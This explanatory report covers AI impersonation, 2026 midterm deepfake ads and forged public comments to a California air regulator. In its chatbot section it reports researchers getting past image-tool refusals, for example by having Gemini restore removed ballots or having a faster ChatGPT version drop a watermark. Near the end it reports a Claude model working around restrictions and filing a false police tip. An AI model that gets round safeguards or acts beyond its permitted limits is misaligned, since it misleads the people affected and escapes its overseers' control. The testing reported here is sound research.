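One way is to give officials accounts with verified identities and ignore official requests that arrive anywhere else. The employer confirms each person's identity before issuing an account, ideally face to face. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Goldman that senior officials should keep to secure government channels and avoid apps such as Signal. To protect the accounts, Aviad Mizrachi, who co-founded a security software company, recommends passkeys, secret keys stored on a phone or a small hardware device. At each login, the device signs a new challenge from the service. The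 user has no code to read out to an impostor, and a passkey made for the real site won't work on a copy of it.

This would have stopped the false Rubio only if the recipients had been willing to ignore a Signal message from the secretary of state. It would also have required a system that foreign ministries share, or at least trust. Governments would have to agree on who issues accounts and how quickly to cancel them when a minister leaves office. Quick cancellation matters because the false Kuleba approached Cardin just after the real one had resigned. Staff would also need devices, training and replacements for lost keys. A verified account can still fail if somebody steals an unlocked phone or an insider misuses the account.

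Closing channels also shuts out honest people. A governor whose official phone has broken can't reach the secretary on a private one, and a dissident with urgent information may only have Signal. A public body that has to accept comments from every citizen can hardly close its channels. An office can soften the rule by letting anyone make contact on an open channel but sharing nothing confidential there.

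The other way is to have a rule that no voice or video message can authorise an action by itself. A call from the chief executive may start a payment request, but two people must approve it in the payment system before the money moves, and a contact already on file must confirm any change of bank details. The employee does not have to judge whether the voice is real. A genuine chief executive has to follow the same steps, so the employee can ask for them without accusing the caller of anything.

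The rule slows every genuine request, and it fails if senior people get exceptions, because an impostor will claim to be one of them. A second voice should not count as the second approval, because two fake callers can appear to confirm each other. The defendants in the $129 million case allegedly imitated both executives and lawyers. The rule also applies only to actions. Cardin's opinion on missiles would have been valuable to a foreign government even if he authorised nothing, so officials also have to be careful about what they say on an unverified call.

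### When nobody can be reached

All of these defences can block a genuine message in an emergency. The secretary's aircraft may have lost its connection, the phone network may be down, or the only person who knows the code word may be in hospital. An impostor can invent the same circumstances to explain why nobody should call back.

As with the trains in Lancaster, whether to act anyway depends on which mistake would be worse. If L is the loss from obeying a fake request and W is the loss from ignoring a genuine one, acting is better when the chance that the request is genuine exceeds L / (L + W). Suppose a caller who sounds like Rubio asks a governor to open an airport to evacuees. If a needless opening costs $100,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $10 million, the governor should agree if the chance that the call is real is more than about 1%. If the caller asks for a secret file instead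 and the two costs are reversed, the governor should agree only if that chance is more than about 99%.

The figures are invented, and nobody will work out such figures during a crisis, but an office can do so beforehand and list the few things its staff may do on an unconfirmed call. These should be easy to undo, such as putting crews on standby or freezing a payment. Sending money or documents should stay off the list even if the caller sounds desperate, and that will occasionally hurt somebody whose emergency is real. Naming deputies and keeping a duty desk open all night make such cases rarer, but a small ministry may struggle to pay for the staff.

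## AI-generated advertisements and fakes in the 2026 US midterm elections

Political advertisers showed voters far more synthetic media before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided control of Congress, than in any earlier American campaign. An impostor on the phone needs to fool only one person who can act, but changing an election with a fake requires swaying thousands of voters or keeping them at home. Hardly any of those voters will call anyone to check whether what they saw or heard is real.

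### How many ads there were and who paid for them

In 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, started counting ads made or enhanced with AI. Its May report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found at least $19.7 million in spending on them. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, gives the group's figures up to 11 October as 220 ads and $137 million.

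Nine days after the vote, Deck (2026) published a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting the journalism institute Poynter. It is unclear whether this is Wesleyan's final count or somebody else's. Deck adds that the total is more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on such ads in 2024, which would make the 2024 figure about $60,000. Wesleyan wasn't yet counting AI ads in 2024, so some of the growth may come from people having started to look for them.

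The $187 million spent on identified AI ads was no more than about 3% of all ad spending for the election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put the total above $7 billion by late October. The tracking company AdImpact estimated more than $10 billion, as Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

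Republicans ran most of the AI-generated ads. In September, Republican candidates and groups accounted for 80% of the ads and 83% of the spending, compared with 11% and 14% for the Democratic side. Deck later put the Republican share of the ads at 90%. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), noted that AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the White House, which posts AI-generated attacks on Trump's critics, had set the tone. Democrats mostly avoided such ads and argued that a party that used them couldn't be trusted, according to a Washington Post passage in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

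Wesleyan's staff find the ads by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for visible signs of generation. They call the result an undercount, since viewers can't tell when AI has tidied up an ad's background. The method probably also overstates how often advertisers disclose their use of AI, because a disclaimer makes an ad easier to find. In September, 69% of the listed ads carried no AI disclaimer, and the true share of AI ads without one is presumably higher. The party gap could be slightly exaggerated too, because a deepfake of an opponent is easier to notice than most other uses.

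Not all of the 220 ads were attempts to deceive. One New York ad was an obvious fantasy about a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children under Governor Kathy Hochul. Others were realistic. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, ran deepfakes of the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments and did not disclose the use of AI. Georgia law doesn't require disclosure. A group in Michigan disclosed its use of AI prominently, both in writing and aloud, but its ad still contained damaging fabrications: a family photograph of the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

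### The Paxton campaign's fake James Talarico

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the Senate, had released the best-known of these ads by early September. It shows a synthetic version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, sitting at a desk and rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary, isn't a Christian, and says "let there be six genders". By the end, the synthetic Talarico is using crayon to draw himself with a crown on an open Bible. Dale Leal describes the voice and image as realistic but the scene as implausible. After 20 seconds, a notice appears at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence."

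The desk, the crayons and the performance are invented, but the words are partly Talarico's. In a 2021 debate in the Texas legislature, he said that God is nonbinary and that science recognises six biological sexes. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that the ad combined several real remarks, changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context. The notice tells viewers that AI made some of the pictures, but not which words he spoke or that he never spoke them together.

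Selective quotation is much older than AI. In May, PolitiFact had already examined a Paxton ad that left out part of Talarico's remarks about a "giant welcome mat" at the border. A deepfake adds a memorable scene in which the candidate appears to say the edited version himself. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Walker that using the deepfake may have been a mistake, and that Paxton would probably have done better to use only the real quotations. The fabrication let Talarico criticize the video rather than defend his own words. He told NBC that such videos were "lying about a candidate in this race" and that he had tried to ban them as a state legislator.

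Anyone could check the ad against recordings of what Talarico had said, and reporters did so within days. Such checks are easy, but they also harm the victim, because every article that corrects the ad repeats the attack. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, suggests that getting people to watch and share such ads may have become as important as changing anyone's mind. The spending figures fit that idea. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), Paxton spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with his party, in a race that drew over $112 million. Many of the people who saw the fake Talarico probably did so on social media or in the news, and ad spending figures would not include those views.

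Talarico won. Pro-Republican advertisers had outspent his side by almost three to one in early October.

### What chatbots refused and what they made

Campaigns can hire professionals to make such footage. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested what anyone else could get from popular AI tools. The study ran from February to August 2026, with further tests in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), by one of the researchers, describes the results.

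In one part of the study, the researchers tested whether six chatbots would endorse false claims about matters such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens. They took the claims from the profiles and social media posts of people who deny election results, and put them to the chatbots in writing. All six consistently declined to endorse them, even under pressure, but they made smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

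The researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive pictures, video and audio, and every tool they tested produced some. The results included a person stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo on official-looking letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots also failed to recognise such fakes, including ones they had made.

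Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, made a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. When the researchers uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, it did. One version of ChatGPT would not make the government memo without a watermark reading "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE", but the faster version of the same product removed the watermark when asked.

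By October, OpenAI had closed that gap, and ChatGPT answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. But Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the order's text was garbled.

The chatbots and image generators responded differently even though the same companies make both. One likely reason is that a chatbot can check a written claim against known facts and refuse to endorse it if it is false, while a picture of a man at a drop box makes no explicit claim. The same picture could illustrate a novel or a training course for election staff. Refusing to generate it also offers limited protection, because people can run free image generators without such restrictions on their own computers. The tests show that a persistent user can get realistic fakes from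 mainstream products, but not how often an ordinary request succeeds or whether anyone believed the result.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. The operation depended on fooling editors and on readers' trust in their outlets. An editor could probably have exposed the fake journalists with an out-of-band check, such as insisting on a video call or phoning a previous employer, but a small outlet that needs free copy may not think each new contributor is worth an hour of checking. OpenAI could see how the operatives used ChatGPT, but that doesn't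 show how many readers the stories reached or influenced.

### Earlier fakes in Slovakia and New Hampshire

Talarico had two months to answer Paxton's ad, but the targets of a fake recording in Slovakia had only two days. The audio spread on social media on 28 September 2023, just before a parliamentary election. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law bans campaigning just before a vote, which made the denial harder to spread. Šimečka's party finished second, about five points behind Robert Fico's party.

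*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that the evidence doesn't support many commentators' claim that this was the first election decided by a deepfake. Fico's party had led most polls that year, and many other false stories were already circulating, some of them spread by prominent politicians. Nobody measured how many people heard the recording and changed their vote. It may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to explain a five-point gap by itself.

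In January 2024, calls in New Hampshire used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The calls only had to convince his supporters to save their votes for November, without changing anyone's opinion of him. Biden wasn't on the ballot but won easily through write-in votes. No one knows how many people stayed home because of the calls.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls and broadcasting, imposed the $6 million fine on Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned the calls, for making them appear to come from the phone number of a former state party chair. Falsifying the caller's number in this way is an offence whether or not AI is used. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He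 said he had wanted to warn the country about AI, and his defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges.

### Whether such material changes votes

Observers disagreed about the effect of the midterm ads. Political strategists and experts thought they seemed to work, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Javaid (2026), published after the vote, was headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans, who had run most of the ads, suffered heavy losses, but election results can't show whether the ads worked. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and Talarico might have won by more if nobody had made a deepfake of him.

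Experiments can isolate an effect because researchers choose at random who sees what. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed Americans an invented scandal about a senator as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written report. The video convinced up to half of its viewers, and the other formats did about as well. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 278 participants a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion. Those who saw it thought less of the politician afterwards, but on average no less of his party.

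These studies measure what people believe or feel minutes after a researcher shows them a clip, not how they vote weeks later, after they have seen many other ads and the victim has replied. Disclosure may not help much. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that viewers who know an ad is synthetic may still be left with bad feelings about the person in it.

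Research on ordinary political ads gives a rough idea of how much a deepfake could change a vote. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 experiments on ads from the 2016 presidential election. The average ad moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, measured soon after viewing. If a deepfake worked as well as an average ad, a third of voters saw it, and the effect lasted until election day (a generous assumption), the sponsor's share of the vote would rise by about 0.23 points, or 23,000 votes out of ten million. That would be enough to decide only a very close race. A particularly shocking fake could do better than average, and one that looks crudely made could lose votes.

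Two experiments from 2026 found much larger effects from AI, but of a different kind. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because most persuasion studies measure only opinions, not actions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

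Neither experiment tested a fake recording or measured votes. A conversation, unlike an ad, can also answer a doubt the listener has just raised. People usually hold their party loyalty more firmly than an opinion on one economic policy, so the 21-point figure would probably be much smaller if the question were whom to vote for. The two studies suggest that AI persuades best when it makes a sustained argument to someone who is paying attention. Paxton's ad made no such argument, and it reached mostly people who already supported a party.

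Deepfakes are therefore unlikely to have changed many votes in 2026 by changing opinions of candidates. Election officials have better reasons to worry about the New Hampshire method, and they do, because a false message about when, where or whether to vote doesn't have to overcome anyone's loyalties and can do its damage in a day. The best way to check such a message is to ask the local election office, which takes a few minutes, but voters are unlikely to ask unless they have some reason to doubt the message.

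### Dismissing genuine recordings as fakes

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that he worries more about the liar's dividend that comes from calling real footage fake than about people believing synthetic media. Katie Sanders, the editor of PolitiFact, expressed a similar fear to The Texas Tribune (2026) during the Texas primaries, saying that people who can't believe what they see may become inclined to believe nothing.

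The best evidence that the excuse can work is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive, and some then read a statement from the politician calling the story false. The denial won back some support among participants who had only read about the scandal, and helped the politician more than an apology or silence. It had little or no effect on those who had watched a video of the scandal.

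That last result is reassuring but may be out of date. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing synthetic video, so a participant could reasonably treat footage as proof. Someone who watched a fake video of Talarico last September has less reason to do so. Repeating the video experiment today would be cheap and more informative than another round of predictions.

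In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other politicians, but investigations found the recording genuine. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025), a small study, classified 105 of the most popular replies to his statement. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% accepted his claim.

This looks like a failed liar's dividend, but the reasons people gave are less encouraging. Many argued that the recording had overlapping voices and inside jokes that AI could not produce, a fair point in 2023 but a weaker one now. Others simply didn't trust Ardol. Mohamed also examined replies to a fabricated recording of Sudan's army chief and found that 82.1% were distrustful, mostly because of who posted it or what the poster said about it. Commenters thus rejected both Ardol's denial of a real recording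 and the fabricated recording for much the same reasons, and a politician with loyal followers might have been believed in either case. The most popular replies are also a poor sample of the public, since people who believed Ardol had little reason to reply.

No comparable measurement exists for the midterms. A candidate who dismisses a real recording as fake risks being caught in a lie if a second witness or a longer version of the recording confirms the embarrassing remark. Campaigns can protect themselves against false accusations by keeping complete, dated recordings of their own events. This takes little more than a camera and storage, but it does not help with private conversations, where most damaging recordings are made.

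### The law on political deepfakes

No federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political ads. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule on them. It said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of technology, but that ban mainly covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent's campaign. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so automated calls that use one generally need the recipient's prior consent. The FCC also proposed requiring broadcasters to announce AI use in political ads but has not adopted the rule.

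The states have filled some of the gap. Four prohibit certain uses of deepfakes in political ads, and 27 more require some form of disclosure, according to Solender. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of laws for the many ads that carry no disclosure. According to The Express Tribune, many of the laws apply only to campaigns and not to social media users who spread the same material.

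Even a ban can have little effect on a particular ad. Since 2019, Texas has made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or influence the result, if its maker intended it to deceive. Paxton released the deepfake of Talarico about two months before the vote, with a notice on the screen. A prosecutor would have had to argue that leaving it online in October counted as publishing it again, and that a campaign that admitted using AI still meant to deceive.

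Stricter laws have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which gives political speech its strongest protection. In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad in which a cloned Kamala Harris called herself unfit for office. California then passed one law that let courts penalise people for spreading materially deceptive election content and another that made large platforms remove or label it. Kohls and other plaintiffs, including the platform X, challenged the laws. In August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez struck down both. He held that the law on speakers violated the First Amendment and that the law on platforms conflicted with a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

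Opponents of such laws argue that, even if deepfakes are harmful, the officials or judges who decide which political content is deceptive will have political views of their own. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Politicians often exaggerate, satire relies on attributing invented words to real people, and the victim of a false ad can usually respond to it. The threat of lawsuits may also discourage candidates from making jokes. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, for lacking a "materially deceptive" label. Blakeman called the ad satire.

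Supporters reply that a deepfake differs from an ordinary lie. Voters who hear Paxton say that Talarico wants to rewrite the Bible know they are hearing an opponent's opinion, but a fake video of Talarico doing it looks like evidence, so they lose their usual reason for discounting an attack. A narrow law could cover only realistic footage of an identifiable person doing or saying something that never happened, exempt obvious satire, and require a label instead of removal. Courts have long accepted rules that require political ads to name their sponsor, and an AI label is a similar requirement.

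This reply is a strong defense of a short, factual notice but a much weaker defense of a ban. Some research on disclaimers suggests that viewers remain influenced by a fake even when they know it is fake. If so, a label does little to prevent the harm that justifies requiring it. Labels can also be too large, as California's law required text that would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. There is little evidence that deepfakes change votes, so for now the case for going further than labels has to rest on harms that nobody has measured.

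Television stations can act faster than courts, but only against some advertisers. They may refuse an ad from an outside group, so they were free to drop the beauty treatment deepfakes when Ossoff publicly called for the ad to come down immediately. But federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's ad, even a false one. If Paxton had bought airtime for the Talarico deepfake, the stations would have had to run it.

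## Twenty thousand disputed comments to a California air regulator

Before a vote in June 2025, the air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 emails opposing limits on gas heaters. At least three of the supposed senders say they knew nothing about the emails. Unlike a political ad, a campaign like this can work without changing any voter's mind, because it only has to persuade a few officials that voters are already opposed.

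The regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, covers four counties with more than 17 million residents. Its staff had spent nearly two years on two rules to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, from gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90% by 2036. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace sold within the targets and $500 for each beyond them, with half those fees for water heaters. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and save $25 billion in health costs by 2053.

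On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. It then voted 7–4 to consider milder options.

Most items on the board's agenda attract five comments or fewer. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organised the email campaign using CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. Twenty thousand messages would mean that up to one in 25 of those people responded, which is believable if they had supported similar campaigns before. Klink has not said who paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules, but that doesn't show the gas company paid.

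### What CiviClick denies

The Los Angeles Times revealed CiviClick's role in February 2026, in an investigation that Government Technology also published as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline presents two disputed claims as facts. CiviClick denies using AI to fabricate messages or sending any without consent. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Clevinger also told Takemura that his company offers AI tools to clients but had not used any of them in this campaign.

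QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, describes how those tools work. The software asks a supporter questions, such as how a tax increase would affect the family budget, and writes an email based on the answers. The email is synthetic, but it expresses the opinion of a real person who agreed to send it. Someone who rushed through the questions might not recognise the email later.

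One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. A careless template could explain the first case, and a platform may send many customers' letters from one address, so neither proves forgery. But CiviClick has faced similar complaints elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them.

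Whether people consented matters more than whether AI wrote the text, because forging public comments doesn't require AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that about 18 million were fake. One college student submitted millions in favour of the rules, using invented names. The broadband industry paid for a campaign against the rules, and its contractors submitted millions of comments under real people's names without permission. New York later fined several of these contractors.

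Many of the 2017 comments repeated the same few texts, which helped analysts spot them. A language model can word every letter differently, so investigators now have to rely more on contacting the people named on the letters and asking whether they wrote them.

### What five replies can show

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on comments and asked whether they had sent them or authorised anyone else to. Five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. The district concluded that it couldn't tell whether the whole batch was authentic. A coalition of Californian local governments described the result less carefully, telling legislators that "many" of those contacted had denied signing. The coalition's letter is included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

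Three of the five replies, or 60%, were denials, but five replies are too few to estimate precisely what share of the 20,000 comments was forged. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true figure at least 95% of the time, would run from about 15% to 95%. If 15% of the comments were forged, five replies would include three or more denials only about 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer denials would be about as rare if 95% were forged.

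Getting within ten percentage points of the true figure takes about 96 random replies:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence, 0.1 is the desired margin of error, and 0.25 is the largest possible value of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of forged comments. A sample of 96 would be almost as informative about 20 million comments as about 20,000.

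But 167 of the 172 people didn't reply, so the five who did are very unlikely to be a random sample. Someone angry about a forged comment has more reason to answer than someone who sent a real one and forgot about it. Suppose only 20% of the comments were forged, and 10% of the victims reply but only 2% of the genuine senders do. If the district contacted 1,000 people, 20 victims and 16 genuine senders would reply, so about 56% of the replies would be denials.

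The bias could also go the other way. An invented sender can't reply, and a real victim may mistake an unexpected message from a government cybersecurity team for a scam. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the share of forgeries among the 172 could be anywhere from 1.7%, if only the three comments that people denied sending were forged, to 98.8%, if all but the two confirmed comments were.

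A bigger mailing wouldn't solve this. At the same response rate, the district would have to contact about 3,300 people to get 96 replies, and those replies could be just as biased. The district would do better to choose 100 comments at random and try to reach every sender by phone, post and finally in person. If staff reached 90 of them and 45 denied writing, the share of forgeries among the 100 would be between 45% and 55%, whatever the other ten would have said. Sampling error would still add about ten points either way. At two hours per person and $50 an hour, this would cost $10,000, which is very little for a decision with billions of dollars at stake.

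Nastri said in March 2026 that the district was considering a more "aggressive" check, but it does not appear to have published any results. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four denied sending emails. That makes seven denials out of nine, but it is unclear how the campaigner chose whom to contact. The denials are good evidence that some comments used people's names without their knowledge, but they don't show whether this happened to a few dozen people or to most of the 20,000.

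### Whether the comments changed the vote

The rules would have passed if two board members had voted the other way. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". Evan George of UCLA's environmental law centre, who watched the meeting online, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) that many members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Board member Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

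Klink was more modest when a reporter asked him about the campaign, calling it part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. A consultant has reason to exaggerate his results in an advertisement and to play them down once people start talking about fraud.

The board was under plenty of other pressure. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if it passed illegal penalties on gas appliances. Two days earlier, Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, had urged members to reject the rules, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. Opponents had already got the proposal substantially weakened months before, as the environmental law group Earthjustice complained in *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*. About 250 people joined the meeting in person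 or online, and many objected to the cost. Supervisor V. Manuel Perez said in a statement from his office that he voted no because of the burden on homeowners and small businesses.

Politicians don't always state their real reasons, and the twenty thousand emails may have made it easier for the board to vote against its staff's advice. The emails probably helped the opposition, but the board could well have rejected the rules without them. Even if the emails did decide the vote, that would be a scandal only if a large share of them were forged, because public comment is meant to let real residents change a regulator's mind.

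### What investigators and lawmakers have done

On 18 March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had started by then, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since.

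The officials also asked for an investigation into emails to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator. A business group, the Bay Area Council, had organised an email campaign there through a different platform, Speak4, and at least ten people denied writing the letters in their names. According to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), reporters had traced at least 85 emails to Speak4 by October. In the spring, the regulator's staff had recommended delaying its ban on new gas water heaters by a year. Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026, but neither has said what the money was for.

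The legislature acted faster than the prosecutors. The governor signed its main response, SB 1159, on 30 September 2026, after final votes of 74–0 and 37–0. Under the law, AI systems do not count as members of the public with a right to comment or request records (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they send no more than a person ordinarily would.

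The law may do little about a case like this one. The committee that reviewed the law noted that no agency treats AI systems as people anyway. The ban covers only impersonation that uses AI, so a company that forged letters from an ordinary template would not break it. The section containing the ban also sets no penalty. Agencies may use detection tools that AI companies must provide under another state law, but the committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, and public comments are mostly text.

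A second law, AB 1736, avoids the first of these problems because it applies whether or not anyone used AI. Signed in July, it bars companies that employ lobbyists from faking public support or using people's names without permission, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026). Existing law already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support. But the new law's rule on names covers messages to state officials, so it may not protect a regional board.

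### A false tip that no person sent

An agency can also receive false information that no person decided to send. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

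The tip ended up in the spam category, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time, but a more plausible one might have got through and sent them after an innocent person. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic had the records of what its model did, while the police would have struggled to learn from the tip alone that a model had written it. If they had taken the tip seriously, they could have spent those two months pursuing it.

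A ban like California's would not help here, since it applies only to a person who knowingly uses AI to deceive. The police also could not easily require proof of identity from everyone who submits a tip, because a witness to a murder may be willing to speak only anonymously. The most useful safeguards are for the developer to keep models away from real websites during testing and, if that fails, to warn the recipient quickly.

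### Defending a public inbox

An official who gets a call from a supposed secretary of state can ring back on a known number, but an agency with 20,000 comments from strangers has no known numbers for them and has to automate the check. The simplest way is to email each commenter a link and count the comment only after somebody clicks it. This costs almost nothing and would stop most comments that use a real person's email address without permission. It fails if the forger supplies addresses he controls, which software can create in bulk. Checking phone numbers or home addresses makes forgery harder, but it takes more work and requires the agency to hold more personal information.

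Some agencies have started to revise how they take comments. New Mexico's environment department changed its online portal in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent submissions in favour of a data centre's air quality permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Nastri's agency has also considered a secure portal. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, told Planning Magazine that agencies should be able to validate who commenters are and what type of community they represent.

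Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected to SB 1159 on the grounds that identity checks deter genuine commenters. They argued that officials could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a comment without questioning the sender, and that an agency might dismiss an inconvenient critic as a machine. California's open meetings law lets people address local bodies under an alias. A tenant who complains about a landlord, or an employee who reports a polluting factory, may have good reason to use one.

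Commenters risk exposure because comments are often public records. California Environmental Voters announced that environmental groups had built a search tool from the South Coast comments so that people could check whether somebody had used their names. An employer could presumably use the same tool to look up a worker. Forgery also violates people's privacy, and it denies them the choice of staying silent.

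An agency can avoid much of this conflict if it accepts anonymous comments and considers their arguments, but reports separate totals for confirmed and unconfirmed senders. It can also announce in advance that it will phone a random sample of the confirmed senders before the vote. Board members would then know how much weight to give the totals.

Staff should give the total little weight in any case. Even if all 20,000 emails had been genuine, they would have come from at most about 0.1% of the district's residents, and the sample would not have been random because a paid campaign had sought out people likely to object. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would measure public opinion to within about three percentage points, apart from any bias caused by people not answering. Staff can then judge the comments by their arguments. If 20,000 letters say that heat pumps cost too much to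 install, the agency has one argument to answer, and the number of letters doesn't affect how good it is.

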